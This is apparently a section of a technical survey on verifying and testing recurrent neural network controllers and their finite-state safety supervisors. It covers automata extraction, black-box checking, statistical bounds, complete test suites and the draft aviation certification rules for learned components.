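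*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple way to extract a machine. The initial state is the network's hidden vector before any input. The procedure applies each possible input to that state, records the resulting vectors, and continues from those. It treats a new vector as an existing state if the two are indistinguishable. If every input eventually leads to a state already recorded, the machine is complete. A network that outputs whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s may need only two states, however long the input.

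Merging two equal vectors introduces no error, because a deterministic network behaves identically from both. Usually the vectors are only close, and the difference between them may grow later. Proving that the machine approximates the network then also requires a proof that the network shrinks such differences, as in the earlier calculation for networks that forget.

Researchers have extracted finite machines from recurrent networks since the 1990s. In 2019, Koul, Fern and Greydanus added a layer to a policy network to round its hidden values, so that the network itself merges similar hidden states. Even with rounding, the number of possible states can be enormous. In 2021, Carr, Jansen and Topcu extracted machines from recurrent networks to verify the machines' performance.

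Other methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, not its hidden vectors. Passive automata learning builds a machine from a fixed set of recorded runs, while active learning chooses new inputs as it goes. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents a passive method for networks with a very large or infinite set of possible inputs.

### Small machines for large planning problems

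Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extracted machines from policies for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In these decision problems, actions can have random effects and the agent sees only part of the situation. Hudák and colleagues trained a recurrent policy with a 32-unit memory layer on each problem and recorded over a million steps of its behaviour. They then compared two extraction methods:

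- Alergia, an automata learning algorithm, arranges the recorded runs in a tree that branches wherever two runs differ. It then merges points in the tree if a statistical test finds no difference between the behaviour that followed them.
- The self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network (SIG) is a second network that learns to imitate the policy. Its only memory is a choice among a fixed number of states. Running it once for every combination of state and observation gives the complete machine.

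The table compares the machines with the original networks. Higher values are better, and the last three rows give probabilities of success. The network values are estimates from simulation, while the machine values come from exact calculations.

| Problem | Network | Alergia (states) | SIG (states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| rocks-16 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
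| network-3-8-20 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 (3) |
| network-5-10-8 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| intercept-16 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 (3) |
| evade-n17 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
| drone-2-8-1 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

The SIG machines came within 5% of the network on every problem, and the Alergia machines within 10%. Three states were enough for this, which is encouraging, but that number doesn't measure how much memory the networks used, because Hudák and colleagues chose three as the maximum. They also made the imitating network larger than the original so that it could do as much as possible without memory.

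In a second, harder set of experiments, a single policy had to handle up to 12,000 variants of a task. On one of these tasks, avoid-large, the small machines fell further behind the network as it improved, even though SIG could use ten states. When Hudák and colleagues let the imitating network keep a continuous memory instead, it performed as well as the original, so the loss came from the limit on memory.

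### Replacing the network or describing it

Hudák and colleagues use the extracted machine as the controller in place of the network, so the finite-state assumption holds by construction. A program called Storm combines the machine with the model of the task and calculates how well the machine performs. For the drone problem, the model has 520,000 states and the SIG machine has three, so Storm has at most about 1.6 million combinations to analyse. If the machine imitates the network poorly, the calculated performance is lower, but the calculation is still correct. The result does depend on the model of the task, which may differ from the real plant.

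A program can also compare a deterministic machine directly with a specification, without a test suite. The machines that Hudák and colleagues extract choose their actions at random, so an engineer would have to make them deterministic first. This might reduce performance, since random actions gave the best results in preliminary experiments with the networks.

An engineer may instead want to keep the network, perhaps because it performs better, and use the machine only to describe it. The values in the table do not show that such a description is accurate, because two policies can have the same average result while choosing different actions.

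A complete test suite could settle the question, with the extracted machine as the specification and the network as the system under test. But the tester would again need a limit on the number of the network's states, or on how far away they are, and a three-state description does not provide one. Similarly, Alergia is theoretically guaranteed to find the finite machine behind the policy only if there is one and the data is unlimited.

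The number of inputs can be an obstacle too. The evade problem has 158,000 possible observations. With just one extra state, the tester would have to try 25 billion two-input sequences from each state of the machine.

### Learning a machine by testing it

Active automata learning uses tests to correct the machine as well as to check it. The usual loop has three steps:

1. The learning algorithm runs input sequences on the system and builds a hypothesis, which is an FSM that agrees with all the outputs so far.
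2. A test suite generated from the hypothesis looks for an input sequence on which the system behaves differently.
3. If the suite finds one, the algorithm corrects the hypothesis, usually by adding states, and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* gives the simple example of a coffee machine that charges one euro per coffee and remembers a second coin. An early hypothesis has only two states and ignores the second coin. The test "coin, coin, coffee, coffee" reveals the mistake, because the machine serves a second coffee where the hypothesis predicts none.

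If the suite in step 2 is complete for k extra states, and the system has at most k more states than the final hypothesis, then that hypothesis is correct. The tester counts k from the final hypothesis, so a larger hypothesis leaves fewer extra states for the suite to cover. However, the loop also stops if the system has a fault too deep for the suite to find.

Running the test suites takes up most of the time. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, the source of the earlier example of leaving out two of the coffee machine's inputs, tries to reduce this time. It proposes three ways to guess which inputs matter, such as ignoring those that have had no effect so far. Its algorithm switches between these and the full set of inputs, favouring whichever has exposed the most mistakes. The experiments used 23 models of control software from ASML, a manufacturer of chip-making machines.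 The models had 25 to 289 states and 10 to 177 inputs. Limited to 100 million inputs and resets, the new method learned 12 models in at least 80% of attempts, compared with three for the standard method. Both methods chose tests at random from an infinite set, so neither guaranteed completeness when it stopped.

### Looking for violations before the model is finished

A tester who only wants to find violations of a requirement does not have to learn the whole system. In 1999, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed black-box checking, which checks each intermediate hypothesis of the learning algorithm against the requirement. If a hypothesis violates it, the tester runs the input sequence that produced the violation on the system. Either the system violates the requirement too, or the hypothesis is wrong and the algorithm corrects it.

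*Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) evaluates black-box checking on 77 models of communication protocols and industrial controllers. When the algorithm could learn the full model, black-box checking found violations with an average of 3.4% of the input sequences needed to learn the model first and check it afterwards. It also found 94% of the violations in a set of 30 difficult ASML models. One of these models has 3,966 states, but hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to reveal violations of five of its 17 requirements.

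Pellen and colleagues used a subset of the models to compare black-box checking with tests generated directly from each requirement. Black-box checking found every violation in every repetition, while the generated tests found about 70% of them at least once. I don't think we can infer much about complete test suites from this. The generated tests used random inputs, and each had only twice as many steps as the requirement had states, which was often too few to reach deep faults in large systems.

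Pellen and colleagues suggest that complete suites might struggle with these systems because a requirement may have only two states, which gives the tester few starting points for exploring a much larger system. With up to 200 inputs, suites are practical only for k up to 2, and they suspect that many system states are further away than that. Learning helps because it finds input sequences that lead to the system's own states.

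The systems in both evaluations were deterministic machines with finite sets of inputs and outputs, and none was a neural network. The experimenters had complete models of these systems, so Pellen and colleagues could usually stop when a hypothesis was correct, which a tester of an unknown system cannot do.

Researchers have applied automata learning to neural policies, but numerical outputs make this harder. A standard learning algorithm creates a new state whenever two input sequences lead to different later outputs, and a recurrent network's outputs nearly always differ slightly. Allowing a tolerance does not straightforwardly solve this, because two outputs can each be close to a third without being close to each other. Policies that choose from a short list of actions avoid this problem.

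### Proofs that cover every hidden state

An engineer can verify a recurrent network directly by unrolling it, which means copying it once for each time step. The copies form a larger network without memory that ordinary verification tools can check. But the proof covers only the chosen number of steps, and the computation required can grow exponentially with that number.

An inductive invariant can be used to prove safety for input sequences of any length. It is a set of hidden states that includes the initial one and that no input can lead out of. For example, suppose a network has one hidden number h, which starts at zero, and each input x between −1 and 1 changes it to 0.5h + x. Then h always stays between −2 and 2, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 and 0.5 × (−2) − 1 = −2. If the policy acts safely for every h in this range, it acts safely after every input sequence. Marzari and Marchesini (2026)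 point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that precise invariants are hard to compute for nonlinear networks, and that the results are often too conservative to be useful.

Invariants could also prove conformance without a limit on the number of states. The following adaptation is not in their paper. Assign a region of hidden states to each specification state, with the network's initial hidden state in the region of the initial specification state. Then prove two things for every specification state and input:

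- from every hidden state in the region, the network's output is within t of the specified output;
- the network's next hidden state is in the region of the next specification state.

By induction, the network then conforms on all input sequences. The thermostat has two states and two inputs, so this takes four pairs of proofs. Each proof concerns a single step, so a tool for memoryless networks can attempt it by treating the hidden numbers as extra inputs.

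The specification's states don't have to be strongly separable. Finding suitable regions is the difficult part, especially for large networks. Current tools handle controllers with about six inputs well, and a 64-number hidden state adds 64 more. If the proofs fail, the network may still conform.

### How many feasible memories lead to a bad action

Calculated bounds on a network's hidden state often include combinations of numbers that no real history could produce. A policy may act badly in these states without ever doing so in practice. Marzari and Marchesini's method, RNN-ProVe, is designed to exclude such states. For a given situation, such as a robot next to an obstacle, it estimates the percentage of feasible hidden states in which the policy chooses an undesired action.

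The method records pairs of situations and hidden states during training and uses them to train a classifier that recognises feasible pairs. It then draws hidden states at random, keeps those the classifier accepts, and counts how often the policy chooses the undesired action. Hoeffding's inequality, described in the section on randomness, gives an error margin.

Marzari and Marchesini tested policies for two kinds of task. In the navigation task, a robot that sees only neighbouring squares has to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. In the other, two robots have to push a box together, and the undesired behaviour is a robot failing to push when it is in front of the box. The table gives average violation rates, with the error margins they report at 99% confidence.

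| Task | Hidden numbers | All random hidden states | RNN-ProVe | Stated margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.00 |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | – | 1.18% | 1.76 |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | – | 1.73% | 2.12 |

Impossible hidden states distort the results if nothing filters them out. For the smallest grid, a slower method that used the exact set of feasible states gave 1.44%, almost the same as RNN-ProVe. It took 223 seconds, whereas RNN-ProVe took less than a tenth of a second once it had the classifier. On the largest grid, the slower method did not finish within 45 minutes.

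The stated margins seem too small, because the proof does not fully account for the classifier's mistakes. It adds the classifier's error rate to the margin, but that rate is a percentage of all the states judged, while the violation rate is a percentage of the accepted ones. On the largest grid, the classifier accepted only 12.7% of the random states and had an error rate of 1.64%. If all of those errors were feasible states that it wrongly rejected, and the policy acted badly in every one, the true violation rate would be about 12% instead of 0.79%. This is an extreme case, but the 99% guarantee is supposed to cover it.

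The percentage is also not the probability of a violation in use. It gives every feasible hidden state equal weight, although the policy may visit some far more often than others. The classifier learns which hidden states are feasible from training histories, so it may reject states that arise only in new situations.

Marzari and Marchesini criticise earlier extraction methods, particularly that of Carr and colleagues, because the work grows exponentially with the number of values in the hidden state. This is a fair objection to methods that divide the hidden space into a grid, but it applies much less to Alergia and SIG, which don't divide it. The policies of Hudák and colleagues had a 32-unit memory layer, as large as any that Marzari and Marchesini verified. However, these newer methods do not prove that the machine behaves like the network.

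The survey by Marzari and colleagues, which both of RNN-ProVe's developers co-wrote, lists recurrent policies as an open problem. Even if a program could recognise every feasible hidden state, calculating exactly which ones are unsafe would be intractable in general. The survey also lists teams of agents, rare failures over long runs, and environments whose behaviour is not accurately known. Transformers are also hard to verify because they use histories of varying length and contain operations that many verification tools handle poorly.

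### Conformal guarantees for whole runs

Conformal prediction turns a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose a tester records the largest error in each of 99 runs and sorts the results. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its largest error has at least a 95% chance of being no bigger than the 95th smallest recorded value, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, so the method also works for systems with memory. Qin and colleagues' bound on the distance between two systems, described earlier, uses the same rule.

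*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines such bounds with a proof about the closed loop. One of its systems is a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. One neural network estimates the car's position from an image, and another chooses the thrust. Proving anything about a network that processes whole images is hard, so Geng and colleagues used conformal prediction to bound the error in its estimates. They then calculated every position and speed the car could reach if the errors stayed within those bounds.

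The bounds varied along the track because the errors were much larger in some places than others. Geng and colleagues used 2,000 simulated runs to set the bounds and another 2,000 to check them. With seven regions, the errors stayed within the bounds throughout 95.2% of the test runs, close to the target of 95%. The calculated ranges were about 20% narrower than those from the best version of an earlier method, which varied the bounds by time instead of position, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48.

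The guarantee covers runs of 90 steps, with starting positions and image noise from the same distribution as the calibration runs. It also requires an accurate model of how the car moves. Geng and colleagues blurred the images to imitate poor conditions, but the bounds cover only that kind of blur. Neither controller in their two case studies was a recurrent network. (The other was a conventional controller for a model racing car.)

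### Every input sequence, or most runs

The methods give quite different guarantees when they succeed:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete suite for the network | conformance within a tolerance | every input sequence | a limit on the number of states or their distance |
| Extracted machine as the controller | the calculated performance | all behaviour of the task model | an accurate model |
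| Invariant for the network | safe actions, or conformance | every input sequence | none about the number of states, but the proof needs the weights |
| RNN-ProVe | a low percentage of bad decisions | feasible hidden states in a given situation | an accurate classifier |
| Conformal bounds with a closed-loop proof | the plant stays within calculated limits | 95% of runs of a fixed length | the same distribution as in calibration, and an accurate model |

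A controller can behave like a combination lock, with four possible inputs and a failure that occurs only after one particular sequence of ten. A random sequence of ten inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the failure, so a guarantee for 95% of runs can be correct even though the controller has this fault. That guarantee may be good enough if the inputs come from ordinary traffic or weather, but not if an attacker who knows the sequence can choose them.

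Qin and colleagues' method for comparing two systems could also compare a network with a deterministic machine extracted from it, without a limit on the number of states. An engineer would feed the inputs from recorded runs of the network to the machine and calculate a 95% bound on the difference between the network's outputs and the machine's. If the machine meets a requirement on every input sequence with a margin larger than this bound, the network meets it in the next run with at least 95% probability.

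## Complete tests of finite-state supervisors, and what certifiers ask for

Engineers can avoid having to determine how much state a network keeps by putting a small program, called a supervisor, between the network and the plant. The network only proposes commands, and the supervisor either passes them on or overrides them. Engineers then test the supervisor completely instead of the network.

The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes two ways to override a network. The supervisor can reject or change individual commands, which is called shielding, or switch control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have already verified. Switching is the basis of the Simplex architecture, which lets a capable but unverified controller run only while a monitor classifies the situation as safe.

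### Eleven tests for an emergency stop

A network with fading memory cannot keep a motor off indefinitely after an emergency stop, but a supervisor with two states can. At every step, the supervisor receives the network's proposal (on or off) and which button is pressed (stop, release or neither), which makes six possible inputs. In its Running state, it passes the proposal to the motor unless someone presses stop, which turns the motor off and moves the supervisor to Stopped. In Stopped, it keeps the motor off whatever the network proposes, and pressing release returns it to Running for the next step.

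If the network proposes "on" while nobody presses a button, the motor runs in one state but not the other, so this input alone distinguishes the two states. Assuming the implementation has no extra states, the HSI method gives eleven tests of two or three inputs each.

Passing the complete tests proves that the supervisor follows its specification on every input sequence. The network's proposals are part of that input, so the result holds for any network, including one with an enormous memory, a planted trigger or weights that keep changing. Engineers can therefore retrain the network without testing the supervisor again.

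This works only if the supervisor has no more than two states and the network has no other way to affect the motor. If both programs share a computer, for example, a memory error in the network's software could overwrite the supervisor's state. The guarantee covers only the emergency stop, not how well the network runs the motor the rest of the time.

If the proposals are numbers, such as torques, the tester has to choose test values carefully, as in Huang and Peleska's method, because a proposed torque of zero looks the same whether or not the supervisor blocks it.

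### A supervisor for a welding robot

Gleirscher and Peleska apply complete testing to a supervisor for a factory cell where a person and a robot weld and assemble parts together. The supervisor watches for three hazards, including a person standing near the active spot welder and a person and the robot using the workbench at the same time. When it detects one, it makes the situation safe, then lets work resume once the hazard has passed. Each hazard can be inactive, active or mitigated, so the supervisor has at most 3³ = 27 states.

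The process starts with a model of the whole cell, in which people and machines can act unpredictably. A program searches the possible supervisors for one that keeps the probability of an accident below a set limit, and it can also favour high productivity or low cost. A tool then translates the chosen supervisor into C++ code. Proving that the translation is always correct would be very hard, perhaps infeasible, so Gleirscher and Peleska test the generated code instead. The tool also translates the supervisor into a symbolic finite state machine, whose transitions depend on conditions such as whether a person is near the welder. A program uses this state machine as the specification, builds a complete test suite from it with the H-method and the input classes described earlier, and runs the tests on the C++ code.

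The outputs are discrete signals, so the tests need no tolerance. The limit on the number of states is also easier to justify than for a network. Gleirscher and Peleska use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to confirm that the program has as many states as the specification and checks the same conditions. If both assumptions hold, passing the suite proves that the code and the specification behave identically.

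They chose the H-method because it needs far fewer tests than the W-method and is easy to understand, which helps when engineers must justify the test generator to a certifier. Its fault domain is narrower than that of HSI, but this matters little when the number of states is known.

A mistake in the testing tools could still hide a mistake in the code. For instance, the same tool produces the code and the specification, so it could introduce the same error into both, and every test would pass. To catch this, Gleirscher and Peleska propose checking the suite's expected outputs against the original model of the cell. They also propose a separate program to confirm that the suite contains every test the H-method requires.

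To find errors in the software that runs the tests, they make small changes to the C++ code and check that each altered version either fails a test or still behaves correctly. If a faulty version passes every test, the test software isn't necessarily broken, because the change may have put that version outside the fault domain, as in the experiments by Hübner and colleagues.

Gleirscher and Peleska describe this as work in progress. They conclude that complete suites are feasible for this kind of supervisor, but publish no test counts or results for the welding cell.

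The tests are only one part of the safety argument. The accident probability comes from the model of the cell, which is reliable only if its assumptions about people and equipment are conservative. If people walk up to the welder more often than the model assumes, the accident rate can be too high even if the code conforms perfectly.

### About 600 tests for a freight train

Eder, Huang and Peleska do give numbers in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*. Their train controller chooses commands itself instead of supervising a network, but like a supervisor it has few states and discrete outputs. Ten times a second it decides whether to accelerate, coast or brake. It brakes for obstacles, slows to 8 metres per second if its position is too uncertain, and stops within 0.6 metres of its destination.

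The conditions in the model divide the inputs into 28 classes, and the equivalent FSM has six states. The H-method produces about 600 tests, none longer than four steps. Two inputs are enough to reach any state, a third tries a transition, and a fourth identifies the state it leads to.

The suite is this small because Eder and colleagues assume no extra states. They argue that static analysis can find the number of states, since source code must be available for safety-critical software anyway, and that code generated directly from the model is certain to have six. With no extra states, the tester has to try 6 × 28 = 168 combinations of a state and an input. If the number of states is unknown, allowing for one extra state raises this to 4,704 combinations of a state and a two-input sequence, and allowing for two raises it to 131,712 combinations of a state and a three-input sequence.

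Eder and colleagues also make complete testing easier by putting the calculation of the train's position and speed in a separate module. That module uses the sensor readings and its own previous estimates, so it carries real numbers from step to step, which makes a system hard to test completely. The module with the 600 tests receives the position and speed as inputs and has to store only which of six states it is in.

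Some of the tests are physically unrealistic. In one, the train is far from its destination and standing still, then close to it and moving, then far away and standing still again. A computer can easily produce such jumps when it tests the software alone, but on a real train somebody would have to falsify the position readings. The tests also end abruptly, sometimes while the train is accelerating, so joining them does not make a realistic journey.

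Eder and colleagues therefore propose separate tests of the whole train, based on routes with events such as obstacles and poor position signals. Most would run in simulation. The tests on the real train should cover every transition of the model that occurs in normal operation, but could leave out those that occur only after sensor errors. Because the complete suite has already shown that the software matches the model, covering the model's transitions also covers the software's. This coverage does not provide an estimate of how often the train will fail.

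The complete suites verify the logic of the source code. Eder and colleagues say they do not intend the suites to earn certification credit for the integrated hardware and software. They cite the requirement in DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the aircraft software standard DO-178C, that "tests executed in target hardware are always required".

Under DO-178C, certifiers also want to trace each requirement to the part of the model that implements it, then to the code and the tests. Showing that the model meets all the requirements and that the code matches the model is not enough, so Eder and colleagues suggest running a second suite generated from the requirements.

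The proposal does not cover neural networks. The train's obstacle detector, which could be a network, appears in the model only as an input that is 1 if there is an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The suite proves that the controller brakes when it receives a 1. Showing that the detector sends a 1 at the right time requires separate evidence, such as the statistical tests of an obstacle detector described earlier.

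### Blind sensors, missing rules and late braking

A correct supervisor can still fail to prevent an accident if the train needs more distance to stop than the detector gives it. At the paper's typical values, a train travelling at 22 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared takes 22 seconds and 242 metres to stop. If the detector first recognises an obstacle at 150 metres, the train hits it at about 14 metres per second, even though the controller brakes immediately and passes every test.

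Engineers could prevent this by adding a rule that limits the speed to 17 metres per second wherever the detector's range is 150 metres. But no conformance test will reveal that the rule is missing, because the specification lacks it too. Engineers have to analyse the train and its controller together to find the omission, as Gleirscher and Peleska do for the welding cell.

If a supervisor relies on a detector that misses 4% of obstacles, it will fail to brake for at least that 4% unless it has another source of information. Sharing sensors with the network is particularly risky because one bad reading could make the network propose a dangerous command and the supervisor approve it.

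The supervisor also has to step in in time. A simple threshold, such as a minimum distance, keeps the number of states small but has to allow for the worst case, so it will often override a network that was about to behave well. The supervisor could instead calculate, while the system is running, which positions and speeds the plant could reach next. The research agenda cites methods that do this fast enough to decide when to switch controllers. However, a supervisor that does this is no longer a small state machine, and a complete suite could cover only its switching logic.

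A train's safe fallback is to stop, but other systems need a more capable one. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land without hitting anything. A simple supervisor may output the command "return", but carrying it out requires navigation that somebody has to verify separately.

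Engineers may also have to find the right threshold by experiment. The agenda recommends testing near known failures to see when a system becomes unsafe, but acknowledges that thresholds found this way do not provide formal guarantees. A complete suite can prove that a supervisor intervenes at 150 metres, but not that 150 metres is enough to keep the system safe.

### What aviation authorities ask for

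Aviation has some of the most detailed proposals for approving learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow.

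Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the public comment period closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released new draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

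In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarised the evidence it looks for. Applicants should define what the system is for and the conditions in which it will operate, then show that it works safely and reliably in those conditions. They should also provide evidence that the training data are representative, that the model generalises to new data and that small disturbances do not disrupt it. Tests should include abnormal situations and edge cases, and monitoring should continue after approval.

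The paper neither mentions nor rules out complete test suites or conformance to a state machine. A supervisor's test results could support the wider safety assessment, but they would not answer EASA's questions about data and generalisation, which concern the network.

EASA has supported other kinds of proof. In EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, engineers used formal methods to check the stability, robustness and intended behaviour of a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. They concluded that such methods can provide evidence for several objectives in EASA's earlier guidance. The network's estimates are for maintenance on the ground, which makes it a much easier case than a network that flies an aircraft.

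The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a more specific standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A presentation of the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a first edition that covers only models trained by supervised learning and then frozen. Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety, and the first edition excludes levels A and B.

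These limits would exclude many of the controllers in the earlier sections. A network trained to imitate a conventional controller could qualify if its failures were not too serious. A network with the same weights could not qualify if it was trained by reinforcement learning, because the standard covers the training process as well as the finished network. A controller that keeps learning in service is also excluded.

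The committee had planned to publish in June 2026, but one ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments. The European working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

| Document | Status | Learned components covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposed rules | comments closed in March 2026, responses pending in September | supervised and unsupervised learning, under human oversight |
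| EASA's new draft guidance | released in June 2026 for comment | adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first edition | draft, due 31 December 2026 | frozen models from supervised learning, up to level C |
| Report on reinforcement learning and ARP6983 / ED-324 | draft, due 30 June 2027 | what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning |

The committee's presentation does not mention complete suites either. It describes a "performance-based" approach, in which safety depends on meeting performance thresholds and on how many errors are acceptable. This is closer to the statistical methods in the earlier sections than to a proof that covers every input sequence.

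However, the draft applies only to the learned part of a system. Conventional software around it, including a finite-state supervisor, stays under DO-178C and its supplements. One of these, DO-333, already allows formal methods, including model checking, which examines every behaviour of a model. Eder and colleagues argue that running a complete test suite on code is a form of model checking. DO-333 comes closest of all these rules to recognising model-based completeness, but this is the researchers' interpretation, not an authority's ruling.

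A supervisor might also make the network easier to approve. The rigour the draft requires depends on how a failure would affect the aircraft, and a reliable supervisor can make the network's failures less serious. A safety assessment of the whole system, including the sensors and the time available to intervene, would have to justify this.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report by American researchers on ways to verify and validate learned components, also says it is uncertain how to certify them with confidence for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance.

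### Conformance to requirements instead of a state machine

The research agenda's proposal to test whole systems against explicit requirements appeared in October 2026 under the name "conformance-driven validation". In the complete-testing literature, conformance involves comparing outputs with those of an FSM, which this proposal does not do.

The tests describe the surroundings symbolically, as objects, their positions and their interactions. A tester can then vary meaningful things, such as where a pedestrian steps into the road, instead of random pixels. The agenda gives two examples of systems that produce such scenarios. TARGET uses a language model to translate traffic regulations into a restricted formal language, then checks the result and turns it into simulated driving scenarios. SAFE reconstructs scenarios from accident reports. In both, the language model's output is only a proposed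 description, which other programs or people have to check.

The agenda recommends deciding when there are enough tests by measuring which objects, interactions and known hazards they have covered. This is more informative than counting how many of a network's neurons the tests have activated. Earlier studies found that activating more neurons does not necessarily reveal more faults. But covering these objects, interactions and hazards does not make the tests complete, and they could miss a fault that only a particular sequence of inputs triggers.

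The agenda reserves formal proof for the parts of the system that engineers can specify precisely, including the monitor and the backup controller. It uses tests to find failures in the rest, without relying on them to rule out every fault. When the monitor's switching logic is a small state machine, a complete test suite is one way to provide that proof.
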